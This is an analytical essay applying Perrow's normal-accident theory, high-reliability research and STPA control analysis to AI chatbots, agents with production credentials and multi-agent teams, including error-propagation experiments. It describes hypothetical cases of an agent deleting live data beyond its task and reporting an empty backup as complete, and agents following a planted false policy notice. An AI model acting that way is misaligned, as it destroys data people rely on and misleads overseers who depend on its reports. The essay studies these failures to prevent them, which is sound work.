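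This is a demanding rule. The organisations that the Berkeley researchers studied understood their technology almost completely and changed it slowly, whereas no organisation understands a large language model that well, and developers replace their models often. A strict reading of the rule would keep AI out of most high-risk work, while a looser reading would allow it wherever staff have the time and information to check its outputs before they do harm. The face recognition example supports the looser reading, because Dietterich accepted a very error-prone tool so long as people could check it.

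His third lesson is that AI should monitor the human organisation for overconfidence, inattention and similar faults, and should have the power to halt operations. This would give software the same authority as the deck sailor, with the same limitation that halting only helps where stopping is safe. An AI that can halt a chemical plant, for example, also needs a safe way to shut it down.

Large technology companies already have some high-reliability practices. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, point to site reliability engineering, the discipline that keeps large online services running. Its central tool is an error budget, an amount of failure that managers agree in advance to tolerate. When a service exceeds its budget, engineers can delay new features, and managers who overrule them must hold a formal review afterwards. Kroll and colleagues attribute the practice's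 success to this advance commitment and to the company's own interest in avoiding downtime. Where safety conflicts with a company's interests, they expect the company to make such a commitment only under outside pressure, such as regulation. Error budgets also suit failures that are small and frequent enough to count, and give little guidance about a catastrophe that must not happen even once.

### Safety as a matter of control

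Perrow and the high-reliability researchers both assumed that accidents start with something failing. Leveson and colleagues reject that assumption, and their main example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft. Its landing legs produced a brief false signal when they unfolded during descent, which engineers knew was normal. The onboard software treated the signal as proof of touchdown and shut down the engines, and the spacecraft crashed. The legs, the software and the engines had all worked as specified, but the designers had not considered how they would interact.

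In engineering, reliability is the probability that a component meets its specification over time and under given conditions, while safety is freedom from unacceptable losses. A system can be reliable without being safe, or safe without being reliable. Before the 1986 accident, engineers had calculated an average of 10,000 years between failures for reactors of the Chernobyl type. A chemical plant can run reliably while poisoning its neighbours, or be safe but useless because it never runs. Improving every component is therefore not enough to make a system safe, including one that uses AI. A model may score well on every test and still cause an accident when someone connects it to the wrong system.

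Leveson's alternative treats safety as a problem of control. Designers state the conditions that must always hold, such as a minimum distance between aircraft, and identify what enforces each one. The controller may be a valve, a program, a manager or a regulator. Each needs a process model, which is a representation of the state of whatever it controls, and feedback to keep that model accurate. An accident happens when the controls fail to enforce a condition, often because a process model has become inaccurate.

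Control-based analysis helps explain Three Mile Island. The operators had a wrong process model of the reactor, and the relief valve's indicator light gave them misleading feedback. An analyst could have found the feedback flaw on the drawings, without predicting any of the accident's four failures, by checking whether the panel showed what the operators needed to know.

Leveson later developed this into a procedure called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the system states that could lead to them. They draw the controllers, their commands and their feedback, and ask how each command could be unsafe. They consider four possibilities: the controller omits a needed command, gives one that it should not, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops too soon or continues too long. Finally, they ask what could cause each case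 and add a constraint to prevent it.

Suppose a company gives an AI agent write access to its customer database and asks it to keep the records tidy. The loss to prevent is the permanent disappearance of customer records, and the hazard is a change to live data that nobody can reverse. An engineer gives the agent its task, the agent sends commands to the database, and the database returns results. The agent's process model is whatever its input and its learned values convey about the state of the database. For the command "delete", the analysis might begin like this:

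| How the command is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Omitted when required | The agent leaves a faulty duplicate in place, and a later update overwrites the good record with it |
| Given when it should not be | The agent deletes live records that its instructions describe as a test copy |
| Wrong time or order | The agent deletes an old table before the copy to a new one has finished |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The agent goes on past the expired records and deletes current ones |

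In the second row, the agent could have the wrong information because an engineer changed the connection settings after writing the instructions. If the live and test databases use the same table names, their replies will look identical and nothing will correct the mistake. As with the Mars lander, every part has worked as specified. The analysts could require each reply to name the database it came from. They could also give the agent a login that cannot delete live data, or make the database block any deletion until a recent backup exists. Ordinary software outside the model enforces the last two constraints, so they hold whatever the model outputs.

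This analysis doesn't require an estimate of how often the model makes mistakes or an understanding of its internal values, which is a large advantage because little is known about either. But it covers only the commands that the analysts list. This is manageable for an agent with four commands, one of which is "delete", but an agent that can run any code it writes has no fixed list of commands and could, for example, also delete the backups.

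Leveson and colleagues have applied the control-based approach to NASA, the US missile defence system and outpatient surgery, among others. These applications show that analysts can use it on large organisations, but not how much it lowers accident rates. In their model of NASA's programme to return to the Moon, attempts to speed up development made the design much less safe and shortened the schedule by less than 2 per cent, because they caused so much rework. Early attention to safety improved both schedule and budget in the model.

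### Warnings that nobody acted on

Perrow's theory also faces the objection that many famous disasters were foreseen. Andrew Hopkins argued in 1999 that the theory covers very few accidents. In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001), he re-examined the theory's central case and concluded that it was not a normal accident, and that management failures, especially in passing on information, explain it well enough. The unsent warnings about Davis-Besse support his conclusion.

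Kroll and colleagues extend the objection to other disasters and to AI. They argue that people knew of the hazards behind events such as Chernobyl, Bhopal and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and did not act, so it is a misconception to call them freak accidents. Perrow had already classed all three as avoidable accidents. But Rochlin and colleagues listed Bhopal and Chernobyl as normal accidents, so specialists have disagreed about which disasters the theory covers.

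Before the *Challenger* launch, engineers repeatedly warned against flying in the cold, but pressure at NASA and its contractor kept their warnings from stopping it. When an internal test at Silicon Valley Bank showed that rising interest rates would endanger the bank, it changed the assumptions in its risk model. It collapsed about two and a half years later. Kroll and colleagues find the same conditions in AI development, including constant time pressure, safety reviewers with no power to stop a release, and benchmark scores used as a substitute for safety. They doubt that an official critic helps much without independence, access to information and influence over the decision.

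Military software offers a closer comparison with AI. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, examined three accidents that other writers had often explained by complex software or poor training:

- In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Its Aegis combat system had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported it as descending. The display had no indicator for rate of change in altitude, although an engineer with combat experience had argued fiercely for one in the 1970s.
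- In 2003 Patriot air defence batteries in Iraq shot down two allied aircraft and locked on to a third. Training exercises had already shown that the system was poor at telling friend from foe.
- In 2017 the USS *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The ship's touch-screen steering conflicted with the Defense Department's own design standards.

Ding traces all three to the way the military bought software. Contractors fixed the requirements early and let operators try the system only near the end, when changes had become too expensive. High-reliability habits would have come too late to prevent the flaws, which even a very good crew would have inherited. On the *McCain*, the commander's workaround of running the steering in backup mode switched off built-in safeguards.

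As a contrast, Ding describes the software that planned flights out of Kabul in 2021, which the Air Force had developed with constant input from users. When the number of flights overwhelmed the software, the team fixed the problem within 12 hours. This was a single 17-day operation, so it is only weak evidence that this way of working prevents accidents.

Perrow's reply about the NRC's 2,000 reports a year applies to these cases too. Investigators who look back from an accident will usually find somebody who predicted it, but they rarely count the similar predictions that came to nothing. But some of the military evidence does not have this problem. Government auditors had gathered their criticisms of Aegis testing before the *Vincennes* fired. In 1991, when a Patriot battery failed to stop a missile that killed 28 US soldiers in Saudi Arabia, specialists had already found the timing error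 responsible and written a fix. They had not treated the fix as urgent because they did not expect anyone to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

Some parts of these accidents also came without warning. One explanation of the *Vincennes* disaster is that Aegis automatically gave the airliner a new track number and its old number went to a US aircraft coming in to land. In one of the Patriot shootdowns, several radars working close together produced false missile tracks, a problem Ding accepts would have been hard to discover during development. Perrow's theory explains these details better than the warnings do, even if better procurement would have made the accidents less likely.

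### False beliefs and what remains of the first premise

Downer's epistemic accidents, such as the one that followed from Boeing's well-founded but false belief about tears in the skin of the 737, are harder to blame on management. In the 737 case, no manager suppressed a warning, because the best available knowledge gave no reason for one. Such accidents can happen without complexity or tight coupling, because one false belief is enough to cause them. Downer expects them mostly in innovative technology, where people have little experience. He also expects them to recur until someone discovers the error, because every copy of a design rests on the same belief. Both points suggest that AI is more exposed to epistemic accidents than established technologies are.

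One AI case that Kroll and colleagues describe lies somewhere between an ignored warning and an epistemic accident. Developers built a model to find patients who needed extra care, and used past healthcare costs to measure how ill people were. Less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated Black patients' needs. The developers could have discovered this with a better check, so their belief was not as well founded as Boeing's. But they were explicitly concerned about bias, and missed it even though they were looking for it.

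Control-based analysis has the same weakness, since analysts can only write constraints for a system as they understand it. If the company in the database example believes its backups work but has never restored one, requiring a backup may protect nothing. The company could test that belief by restoring a backup, but nobody can test every belief a design depends on. The sociologist Barry Turner showed in the 1970s how disasters build up over years of neglected signs, but he did not think that heeding the signs would prevent every disaster. *Barry Turner*, an article on his work, quotes his view that there are ultimately limits "upon our ability to prevent disaster".

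Premise 1 therefore holds as a claim that system accidents can happen, but not as a claim about how often they do. Nobody can reduce the chance of one to zero while a system stays complex and tightly coupled. But people can do a good deal to lower it, and many of the disasters that made the theory famous were avoidable. The best safety records in this literature came mainly from organisations that had made their systems less tightly coupled or understood them almost completely. These records are consistent with Perrow's theory, because they do not show that good management alone is enough when a system is both complex and tightly coupled. How much the premise matters for AI depends on whether AI systems fit that description.

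## Are AI systems interactively complex and tightly coupled?

AI systems do not all belong in one cell of Perrow's grid, because the same language model may answer a schoolchild's questions about volcanoes or run commands on a bank's servers. His checklists give clearer answers for particular uses of a model. Three common ones cover most of the range:

- A chatbot. One person types questions, a language model produces text, and the person decides what to do with it. The model has no tools.
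- An agent with production credentials, which are logins that let it change the live systems a company depends on. An engineer gives it a task, and ordinary software runs its commands as they arrive.
- A team of agents. A manager agent might split a job among a researcher, a programmer and a reviewer, each of them a language model with its own instructions. They exchange text and files, and the team can change live systems too.

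### The complexity checklist

Perrow never specified how many of his eight signs make a system interactively complex. The entries below cover only what happens outside the model, and some are arguable.

| Sign of complexity | Chatbot | Agent with production credentials | Team of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated parts close together | No | Yes: one login may reach test data, live data and backups | Yes: agents share files and memory |
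| Common-mode connections | Partly: many users depend on one model | Yes: one model plans the work and judges the result | Yes: every agent may run on the same model |
| Interconnected subsystems | No | Yes: model, tools, databases, outside services | Yes |
| Few possible substitutions | No | Partly: staff can take over, if they still know how | Partly |
| Unintended feedback loops | Partly: a mistake stays in the conversation | Yes: the agent may later read its own wrong notes as fact | Yes: agents may repeat one another's mistakes |
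| Interacting controls | No | Partly: instructions and permissions can conflict | Yes: each agent has its own instructions |
| Indirect information | No: the user sees the whole output | Yes: staff rely on logs and the agent's summary | Yes |
| Partly understood process | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The chatbot clearly shows one sign, the agent six and the team seven. All three can run on the same model, so the difference comes from what people have connected to it.

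An agent's reports can mislead staff much as the relief valve's light misled the operators at Three Mile Island. For example, an agent may report that a backup is complete because the backup command returned no error, even though the file is empty. *MAESTRO* (2026), which tests teams of agents, found that failed runs often finished without any clear error signal. The language models used as judges also disagreed about what had caused the failures.

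Investigators often lack a diagram of how the AI agents in a team were connected. According to *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026), methods for diagnosing failures in these teams mostly use the record of what each agent did and leave out which agents could read which messages.

The last sign, a partly understood process, applies to every learned model. Perrow contrasted industries that assemble things with industries that transform them. Builders can watch a bridge go up, but nobody can see inside a chemical reaction. Training a model is more like running a chemical plant, where, *Book Review* notes, engineers may know a process works without completely understanding it.

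### One component or billions?

A relief valve has a written specification, so an inspector can tell whether it has failed. The parts inside a learned model have no such specification. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion adjustable values, and nobody assigned a task to any of them. An engineer can therefore say that the model gave a wrong answer, but not that a particular value failed.

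This is a problem for applying Perrow's theory, because a system accident requires several failures that interact. If only the whole model has a job, then the model is one component and a wrong answer is a component failure, however mysterious its cause. On this view, opacity is just the engineers' ignorance. Interpretability, the study of what a model's internal values do, might remove it, much as an X-ray reveals a crack in a pipe. The chatbot would then be a fairly simple system with one unreliable part.

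Better interpretability would make AI systems less complex in Perrow's sense, because his idea of complexity depends partly on what people know: an interaction is unfamiliar only if somebody doesn't know about it. But understanding the parts of a system doesn't mean understanding how they interact. Engineers understood the valves and pumps at Three Mile Island very well. Similarly, a complete description of a model's 175 billion parameters would still leave unexplained the far larger number of ways they can affect one another.

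Interactions inside a single model also cause practical problems. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and other Google engineers, calls this entanglement and sums it up as "changing anything changes everything". Training adjusts all of a model's values together, so if one input changes, retraining can change how the model uses every other input.

A lender might use a model that predicts from people's income and spending whether they will repay a loan. If errors enter the income data, retraining will shift weight from income to spending, because spending is now the better predictor. Errors in the spending data, which used to make little difference, will then affect who gets a loan. The two small faults combine although no designer linked them, and an engineer who tested either one alone might have thought it harmless.

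Sculley and colleagues found the same problem with training settings and the choice of training examples. They also described "undeclared consumers", other systems that use a model's output without its developers' knowledge. Improving the model can then break those systems. Companies that rent a language model face a similar risk whenever the supplier releases a new version.

Interactions have also become harder to inspect. *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) gives the example of machine translation. Early programs labelled the parts of speech, looked up words and supplied the right endings in separate stages. Engineers checked each stage's output and could catch a mistake before it reached the next. A single neural network now does the whole job "end to end", so engineers can no longer check the output of each stage.

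Each command an AI agent issues is text that a person or program can read before it runs, so an agent is easier to inspect between steps than a translation network is between input and output. Whether anyone has time to read the command depends on how tightly coupled the system is.

Whether a bare model is interactively complex depends on how one counts its parts. An agent or a team is interactively complex whichever way one counts, because most of the signs of its complexity come from connections outside the model. Those connections would remain even if interpretability research fully explained the model.

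### Coupling depends on the deployment

Suppose a language model outputs a command that would delete a database. The system has slack if an engineer reads the command and decides whether to run it, but none if software runs it immediately. The model and its output are the same in both cases, so tight coupling cannot be a property of the model.

| Sign of tight coupling | Chatbot | Agent with production credentials | Team of agents |
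|---|---|---|---|
| The process cannot wait | No: the user can act next week | Often: commands run within seconds | Often: one agent's output starts the next |
| Steps follow a fixed order | No | Partly: the agent can vary its steps, but some cannot be undone | Partly: some teams work in a fixed sequence |
| Only one method will work | No | Rarely | Rarely |
| Few spare staff or supplies | No | Depends on the company | Depends on the company |
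| Buffers and substitutes exist only if planned | No: the user can improvise | Yes: someone must have set up backups and limits | Yes |

By this checklist, agents are less tightly coupled than reactors in one respect. When one method fails, an agent can often try another, whereas a reactor's cooling system can remove heat only in the ways it was designed to. But this flexibility also makes the agent's next action harder to predict, which adds to the interactive complexity.

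Much of an agent's tight coupling comes from a few decisions by the people who deploy it, such as how fast it may act and whether it has standing permissions. If an engineer needs a minute to check a command and the agent issues one every five seconds, eleven more will have run before the engineer finishes checking the first. Standing permissions are granted once and cover every later command. They save staff from approving each step, but they also remove the pauses in which staff could have noticed a mistake.

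Automatic hand-offs remove the pauses between agents. A person who forwards the researcher agent's findings to the programmer agent may notice something odd about them, but if software forwards them, the programmer agent may be writing code from a wrong figure a moment later.

Coupling also depends on how many users share a model. A supplier's faulty update can reach thousands of companies on the same day, unless they have some slack, such as being able to stay on the old version while they test the new one.

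Agents can also affect one another without exchanging messages, by competing for the same limited resource. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) tested groups of AI agents that each decided separately whether to use a resource of limited capacity. Larger models overloaded it 72.5 per cent of the time and smaller models 53.8 per cent, although the test conditions for the two sizes were not fully matched. The paper attributes the risk to agents reasoning alike and so all requesting the resource at once. It suggests having each agent request the resource at random instead, with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents. Even then, with ten agents and room for four, each would make a request with a probability of 0.4, and more than four would do so about 37 per cent of the time.

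### Maas's exceptions

Maas identified four features that make AI systems prone to normal accidents: the systems are complex and opaque, they are tightly coupled and fast, the people who build and run them have goals besides safety, and competition makes the other three worse. The first two are Perrow's variables. The last two help explain why companies might keep a system complex and tightly coupled when they could choose otherwise.

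Opacity makes near misses harder to recognise, a problem that Perrow's operators did not face to the same degree. Maas points out that with some AI systems it may be unclear what a near miss would look like. An organisation that can't recognise its near misses can't learn from them, so the first of the five high-reliability habits would be very hard to keep up. People may also have incentives to hide other warnings. A team close to a release date may not report a minor anomaly, and a company may keep an incident secret because the details could reveal how its system works.

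Maas thought it plausible that many AI applications were even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation, but he allowed two exceptions. The first covers decisions that take effect slowly. His example is software that helps judges decide on prison sentences. A biased program is a serious problem, but courts act slowly enough for someone to check its outputs for suspicious patterns. Courts already have a person between the program's output and its effect, so this safeguard adds no delay.

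Medicine still largely fits this exception. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts medical agents into three levels of autonomy. At the first level, an agent drafts a report or marks up a scan, and a clinician must confirm every decision. At the second, it plans the work and uses other software, but a clinician reviews the results before anyone acts on them. At the third, it handles a case from scan to follow-up appointment, and people step in only in unusual cases. The survey draws on over 300 studies and found no current system that fully reaches the third level.

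When an institution acts slowly, people have time to check its decisions, but they may still not do so. Bianchi and colleagues mention an automated system in India that refused food rations to an applicant, who later starved. Starvation is slower than a reactor accident, so in principle there was time to reverse the decision.

Maas's second exception covers fields such as healthcare and transport, where everyone wants the system to be safe and rivals have reason to share what they learn. These incentives should reduce the number of small failures, but they do not make the systems less tightly coupled. By Perrow's strictest definition, a normal accident is one that happens even though everyone is trying hard to be safe.

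Neither exception applies where automated systems fight or compete. On a battlefield or in cyberspace, the data are unreliable, the opponent is trying to make the system fail, and whoever pauses to check may lose. Maas warned of a "flash war", in which rival systems react to each other and escalate a conflict faster than people can follow. Trading programs have moved share prices in the same way.

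### What agents have changed since 2023

Bianchi and colleagues agreed with Maas about complexity but not about coupling. They judged that AI models were "not tightly coupled" because few systems connected one model to another. On their version of Perrow's grid, they placed current AI in the same cell as universities and future AI close to nuclear plants. They had already found some more tightly coupled systems, such as a voice assistant with access to a parent's credit card, which children used to order toys.

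They also proposed adding two factors to Perrow's two:

- Availability: almost anyone can run an AI model, whereas few can build a reactor. Points of failure are therefore spread around the world, among many groups that nobody supervises.
- Incompleteness: a reactor is supposed to work under all normal conditions, but an AI model works only up to some level of accuracy, and often does worse on inputs unlike its training data. Bianchi and colleagues ask whether anyone would accept a nuclear plant that worked correctly 80 per cent of the time.

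Availability and incompleteness both matter, but neither changes a system's position on the grid. A widely available and very inaccurate model can still be loosely coupled. Wider availability means more systems, and therefore a higher chance that at least one has an accident. Incompleteness increases the number of small failures that could combine.

Their judgement on coupling has quickly become outdated. They submitted the essay in September 2022, before ChatGPT came out. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 organisations were using agents to process documents, serve customers and write code for live products, and that some agents were dealing with unknown counterparties on the open internet. The report, which the Australian government commissioned, divides deployments by who governs the agents. In the simplest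 case, one organisation governs all the agents and can stop or change any of them. In a shared marketplace, several organisations follow common rules, but none can stop or change the others' agents. On the open internet, nobody is in overall charge.

These tiers add something that Perrow's checklist lacks. There may be plenty of time to stop a failure but nobody with access to the whole system. Suppose a retailer's purchasing agent and a supplier's sales agent settle into a pattern of absurd orders over a week. Each company can see only half of the pattern, so even a week may not be enough for either to stop it.

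### How teams of agents fail

A checklist shows only that parts can interact, not how often their interactions cause failures. The main evidence on this comes from Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, who examined 1,642 traces, each a record of one team's attempt at a task. The traces came from seven frameworks, which are software packages for building agent teams. Human experts read through traces and worked out a list of 14 failure modes, which fall into three groups:

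- System design problems, such as an agent that repeats finished steps or disregards its instructions. These made up more than 40 per cent of the failures.
- Misalignment between agents, at about a third. An agent might ignore what another has sent, restart the conversation or go ahead with an unclear request without asking.
- Poor verification, which accounts for the rest. The team stops too early, or its check passes a wrong result.

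The teams failed on 41 to 86.7 per cent of tasks, depending on the framework. These rates are out of date because today's models are much better, but the list of failure modes is less dated.

Most of these failures are not system accidents in Perrow's sense. An agent that disregards its instructions or acts against its own reasoning is a faulty component, although Cemri and colleagues count the latter as misalignment between agents. Some failures are even more trivial. *MASLab* (2025) examined an extreme case in which a small model had to recruit a team of agents by listing them in a set format. On two of three tests, more than half of the errors came from getting the format wrong. In the study by Cemri and colleagues, redesigning the teams improved results by up to 15.6 per cent, so some of the failures were avoidable.

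Perrow's theory fits other findings better. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) used the 14 modes to compare failed and successful runs by newer models. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash, needless repetition appeared in 71 per cent of failed runs, but also in 59 per cent of successful ones. This resembles the mostly harmless irregularities that Downer described. Faulty verification appeared in 66 per cent of failed runs but only 14 per cent of successful ones. A mistake usually did little harm unless the check that should have caught it also failed.

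A team of agents can also go wrong in ways that none of its members would alone. *The CASE Framework* (2026) cites experiments in which 24 to 200 agents played repeated games that rewarded matching choices. The groups developed shared conventions, along with collective biases that no individual agent had shown, so testing each agent separately would not have revealed the biases. *EAIR* cites a study that found safeguards on individual agents did not prevent the 15 group-level risks it examined, which included conformity and deference to authority.

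*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that designers could probably predict the most likely kind of failure in a multi-agent system from the arrangement of its agents alone. In its case studies, teams of agents estimated the probabilities of future events, and each arrangement failed in a different way. When agents criticised one another's forecasts, a minority view disappeared under pressure to agree. When they worked in sequence, later agents turned thin evidence into a confident probability. When they had to reach a consensus, their estimates drifted towards a midpoint.

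*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into 17 broad categories and 26 specific types. A random sample of 50 runs was enough to find every broad category but only about 81 per cent of the specific types. Even samples of 2,000 runs sometimes missed a specific type. The rarest types included an agent misreading a tool's output and an agent going along with another agent's wrong answer.

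This is weaker than Perrow's claim that designers cannot anticipate the interactions that matter. Designers who study a few dozen failures can learn roughly what kinds of failure to expect and build general defences against them. They will still meet particular failures that were not in their sample.

### Which team structures spread errors

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted a single error in teams of agents and followed it from one agent to the next. The error was a plausible but outdated notice that a source of data had moved. They put it in the instructions of the first agent to act, then counted how many agents repeated it or relied on it. An agent that explicitly rejected the notice did not count. They tested six frameworks, with three or four agents in each team, and the frameworks fell into three structures:

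| Structure | How the agents communicate | How the error spread | Share of agents affected at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Each agent passes work to later ones | One agent at a time | 100% and 89% |
| Star | Every message goes through a central manager | In a jump, once it reached the manager | 100% and 100% |
| Mesh | All agents read one shared conversation | To everyone within about three steps | 100% and 100% |

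Every team had an agent whose job was to review the work, and this did not reliably stop the error.

Structure affected how fast the error spread, and in a star the starting point also mattered a great deal. The infection rate in the two star frameworks was 100 per cent when Xie and colleagues planted the error in the manager, but only 9.7 and 15.9 per cent when they planted it in a worker. The manager can stop a worker's mistake from spreading, but it is also a common-mode connection through which its own mistakes reach all the workers. A company that adopts a star to contain errors is therefore relying heavily on the manager.

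To explain the mesh results, the researchers fitted a simple model to a second experiment, in which five agents passed on a meaningless codeword. Let β be the chance that one message passes the codeword to an agent that reads it. If k of the agents it reads have the codeword, and their messages act independently, the chance that it picks the codeword up in that round is

1 − (1 − β)^k

The best fit for β was 0.92 in the chain, 0.67 in the star and 0.37 in the mesh, so a single message was least likely to pass on the codeword in the mesh. But each agent there reads four others, and repetition makes up for the weakness of each message. An agent's chance of picking up the codeword is 60 per cent once two of those four have it and 84 per cent once all four do.

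The main experiment may show obedience to a false order more than the spread of an ordinary mistake, because developers train language models to follow their instructions and the outdated notice was in those instructions. In later tests, Xie and colleagues put a plain false claim in an ordinary message. It rarely affected the final result, although it did so in 47 per cent of runs for one combination of framework and task. When they presented the same claim as company policy, it affected at least 85 per cent of runs in five of the six frameworks. The dangerous errors seem to be those that look official, and a real company could introduce one by accident if nobody withdrew an old policy document.

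The other qualification concerns late correction. Xie and colleagues argue that an error gets harder to reverse as agents build on it. They report that a correction at the second step came after 1.0 rounds of contaminated work, and one at the sixth step after 3.9. But these figures measure only how much contaminated work preceded the correction, which would increase with a later correction even if the agents could then fix everything instantly.

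The experiments also used small teams with set tasks, and nobody was hurt when they failed. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* acknowledged in 2025 that there was little data on failures of agent systems in real use, partly because companies have reputations to protect. The experiments show that the mechanism exists and that common frameworks do not block it, but we cannot use them to estimate the yearly chance of an accident.

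### Which deployments are in the dangerous corner

Putting the two checklists together gives a version of Perrow's grid for AI:

| | Mostly linear interactions | More complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | A single model whose score automatically triggers a decision, such as stopping a benefit | Agents with production credentials; teams with automatic hand-offs and access to live systems; rival automated systems in trading, cyber defence or war |
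| Loose coupling | A chatbot whose user checks the answers | Coding agents that work on a disposable copy; medical agents whose output a clinician reviews; teams that draft documents for people to edit |

The dispute over whether a model is one component or billions affects only which column the chatbot belongs in. Counting the interactions inside the model would move the chatbot to the right, next to the coding agent working on a disposable copy. The chatbot would still be loosely coupled, so it would stay outside the dangerous corner.

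A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users is harder to classify. Each conversation has slack, but a bad update reaches everyone at once. If many people act on the same wrong advice in the same week, their separate checks may not help much.

Like Perrow's original grid, this one does not show differences of degree. An agent that can issue only four commands is much less complex than one that can run any code it writes. A team whose manager waits for approval before changing a live system is much more loosely coupled than one whose manager does not. Some systems can also be moved between cells very easily. Rebuilding a reactor to give its operators thirty minutes to respond instead of three takes years and a lot of money, but an engineer can grant or revoke an agent's production credentials in a few minutes.

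Premise 2, that AI systems are interactively complex, therefore holds for most agents and nearly all teams of agents, but is debatable for a model on its own. Premise 3, that they are tightly coupled, holds only for some deployments. In an ordinary company, most of the tight coupling comes from permissions and hand-offs that managers chose to save time. In a contest between automated systems, it comes largely from the opponent, and neither side can loosen it alone without losing some speed.

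## Feedback loops: when they steady a system and when they run away

A thermostat is a feedback loop that makes a house safer. It turns the heating off when a room gets too warm and back on when the room gets too cold. The relief valve at Three Mile Island should have worked similarly, opening under high pressure and closing once the pressure fell. It stuck open, so one of the accident's four failures was the loss of a feedback loop.

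Dietterich's paraphrase of Perrow, in which accidents become normal once a complex system has "sufficiently many feedback loops", is therefore misleading, because the number of loops matters less than whether each one shrinks or amplifies an error. An office block with 500 thermostats has 500 loops and is not unusually dangerous, while the explosion on the *Dauntless Colocotronis* was a normal accident that involved no loop.

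### Loop gain

Let x be the size of an error, measured once a round. Suppose that g times the current error returns in the next round, and that some outside disturbance adds d every time:

x(t+1) = g·x(t) + d

Here g is the loop gain. If g is below one, the error settles at d/(1 − g), the level where x(t+1) equals x(t).

| Loop gain g | Effect |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | A steady disturbance d settles at 2d |
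| 0.9 | It settles at 10d |
| 0.99 | It settles at 100d |
| 1.1 | It never settles, and an initial error grows about 117-fold in 50 rounds |

The settled error rises steeply as the gain approaches one. Raising the gain from 0.5 to 0.6 takes it from 2d to 2.5d, but raising the gain from 0.89 to 0.99 takes it from 9d to 100d. When the gain is above one, the growth can look harmless at first. At a gain of 1.1, an error grows only 2.6-fold in the first ten rounds. Something eventually stops the growth, such as a valve that is fully open, so the formula describes only the early stages.

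A thermostat pushes against the error, so its gain g is negative. At g = −0.5, this feedback steadies the system. A room that is 8 degrees too warm becomes 4 degrees too cold, then 2 degrees too warm, and under a steady disturbance d the error settles at two-thirds of d. At g = −1.1, each correction overshoots by more than the last. The system is therefore stable only if the size of the gain, whatever its sign, stays below one.

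### Delay

A delay can make a steadying loop unstable even if the strength of the correction stays the same. Suppose a room is 10 degrees too warm, and each minute a controller corrects 80 per cent of the error it measures. With up-to-date readings, the error shrinks to 2 degrees after one minute and 0.4 after two. If the readings are two minutes old, the controller keeps cooling the room after it is already too cold. The room is about 16 degrees too cold after six minutes and 22 degrees too warm after ten, and the swings keep growing. With that delay, the loop is stable only if the controller corrects less than about 62 per cent of the measured error each minute.

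This kind of delay makes people act on outdated readings, whereas the slack in a loosely coupled system gives them time to check before acting. The operators at Three Mile Island were working from outdated readings when the computer's printout fell an hour and a half behind.

### Controllers that burst

Unlike a thermostat, which follows a fixed rule, an adaptive controller keeps re-estimating a model of the equipment it runs and adjusts its rule to match. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers found that some of these controllers worked well for a long time, suddenly began to swing back and forth, and then became steady again. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* attributes this "bursting" to the steady periods themselves. While the equipment runs steadily, its readings vary too little to correct the model's estimates. The estimates drift, with no visible effect, until the loop becomes unstable.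 The swings then produce more varied readings, which correct the estimates and steady the loop.

Designers could not predict bursting because it happened only when the controller was running the real plant. They could reduce it with extra safety measures or more complex controllers, but the more complex controllers brought new problems.

Bursting is a good reason not to rely on an old measurement of gain. As with practical drift, the record looks equally good whether or not the danger is growing. A company that keeps retraining a model on quiet, routine data runs a similar risk.

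### Predictions that change what they predict

A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the borrower more interest, which makes default more likely. When the bank retrains its model, the new data partly reflect the old model's predictions. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when repeated retraining settles down. Their condition uses three quantities:

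- ε is the sensitivity of the world to the model, meaning how far the data can shift when the model's values change by one unit.
- β measures how sharply the training signal can change when the data or the model's values change.
- γ measures how steeply the model's error rises as its values move away from the best ones. A high γ means that a small shift in the data can't move the best values far.

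If two versions of the model are each retrained on the data that their own use produces, the gap between them afterwards is at most εβ/γ times the gap before. The ratio εβ/γ is therefore an upper limit on the loop gain, and if this ratio is below one, repeated retraining converges on a single stable model.

In one of their examples, which involves a biased coin, each retraining changes the model's value from θ to μ + εθ. This is the formula for x with gain ε and disturbance μ, and it settles at μ/(1 − ε). But the most accurate value, allowing for the prediction's own effect on the outcome, is μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2, retraining settles at 0.25 although the best value is 0.33, so a stable loop can still settle at the wrong value.

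Retraining can also fail to settle. Suppose an app forecasts a jam on one road, so drivers avoid it and the road stays clear. The retrained app then forecasts a clear road, so drivers return and cause a jam. Perdomo and colleagues give an abstract version in which the model alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

They also simulated a bank that scored 18,357 loan applicants, who could alter three of the ten facts the bank used, such as their number of open credit lines. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly and did not settle when they responded strongly. The guarantee covered only the weakest response tested, but retraining also settled at some stronger ones.

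Later work has widened the guarantee. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) extended it to neural networks, provided that a small change in predictions cannot cause a large change in the data. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) showed that retraining converges for a wider class of problems when it includes data from earlier rounds. But the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that the original guarantee no longer holds if any one of its assumptions fails.

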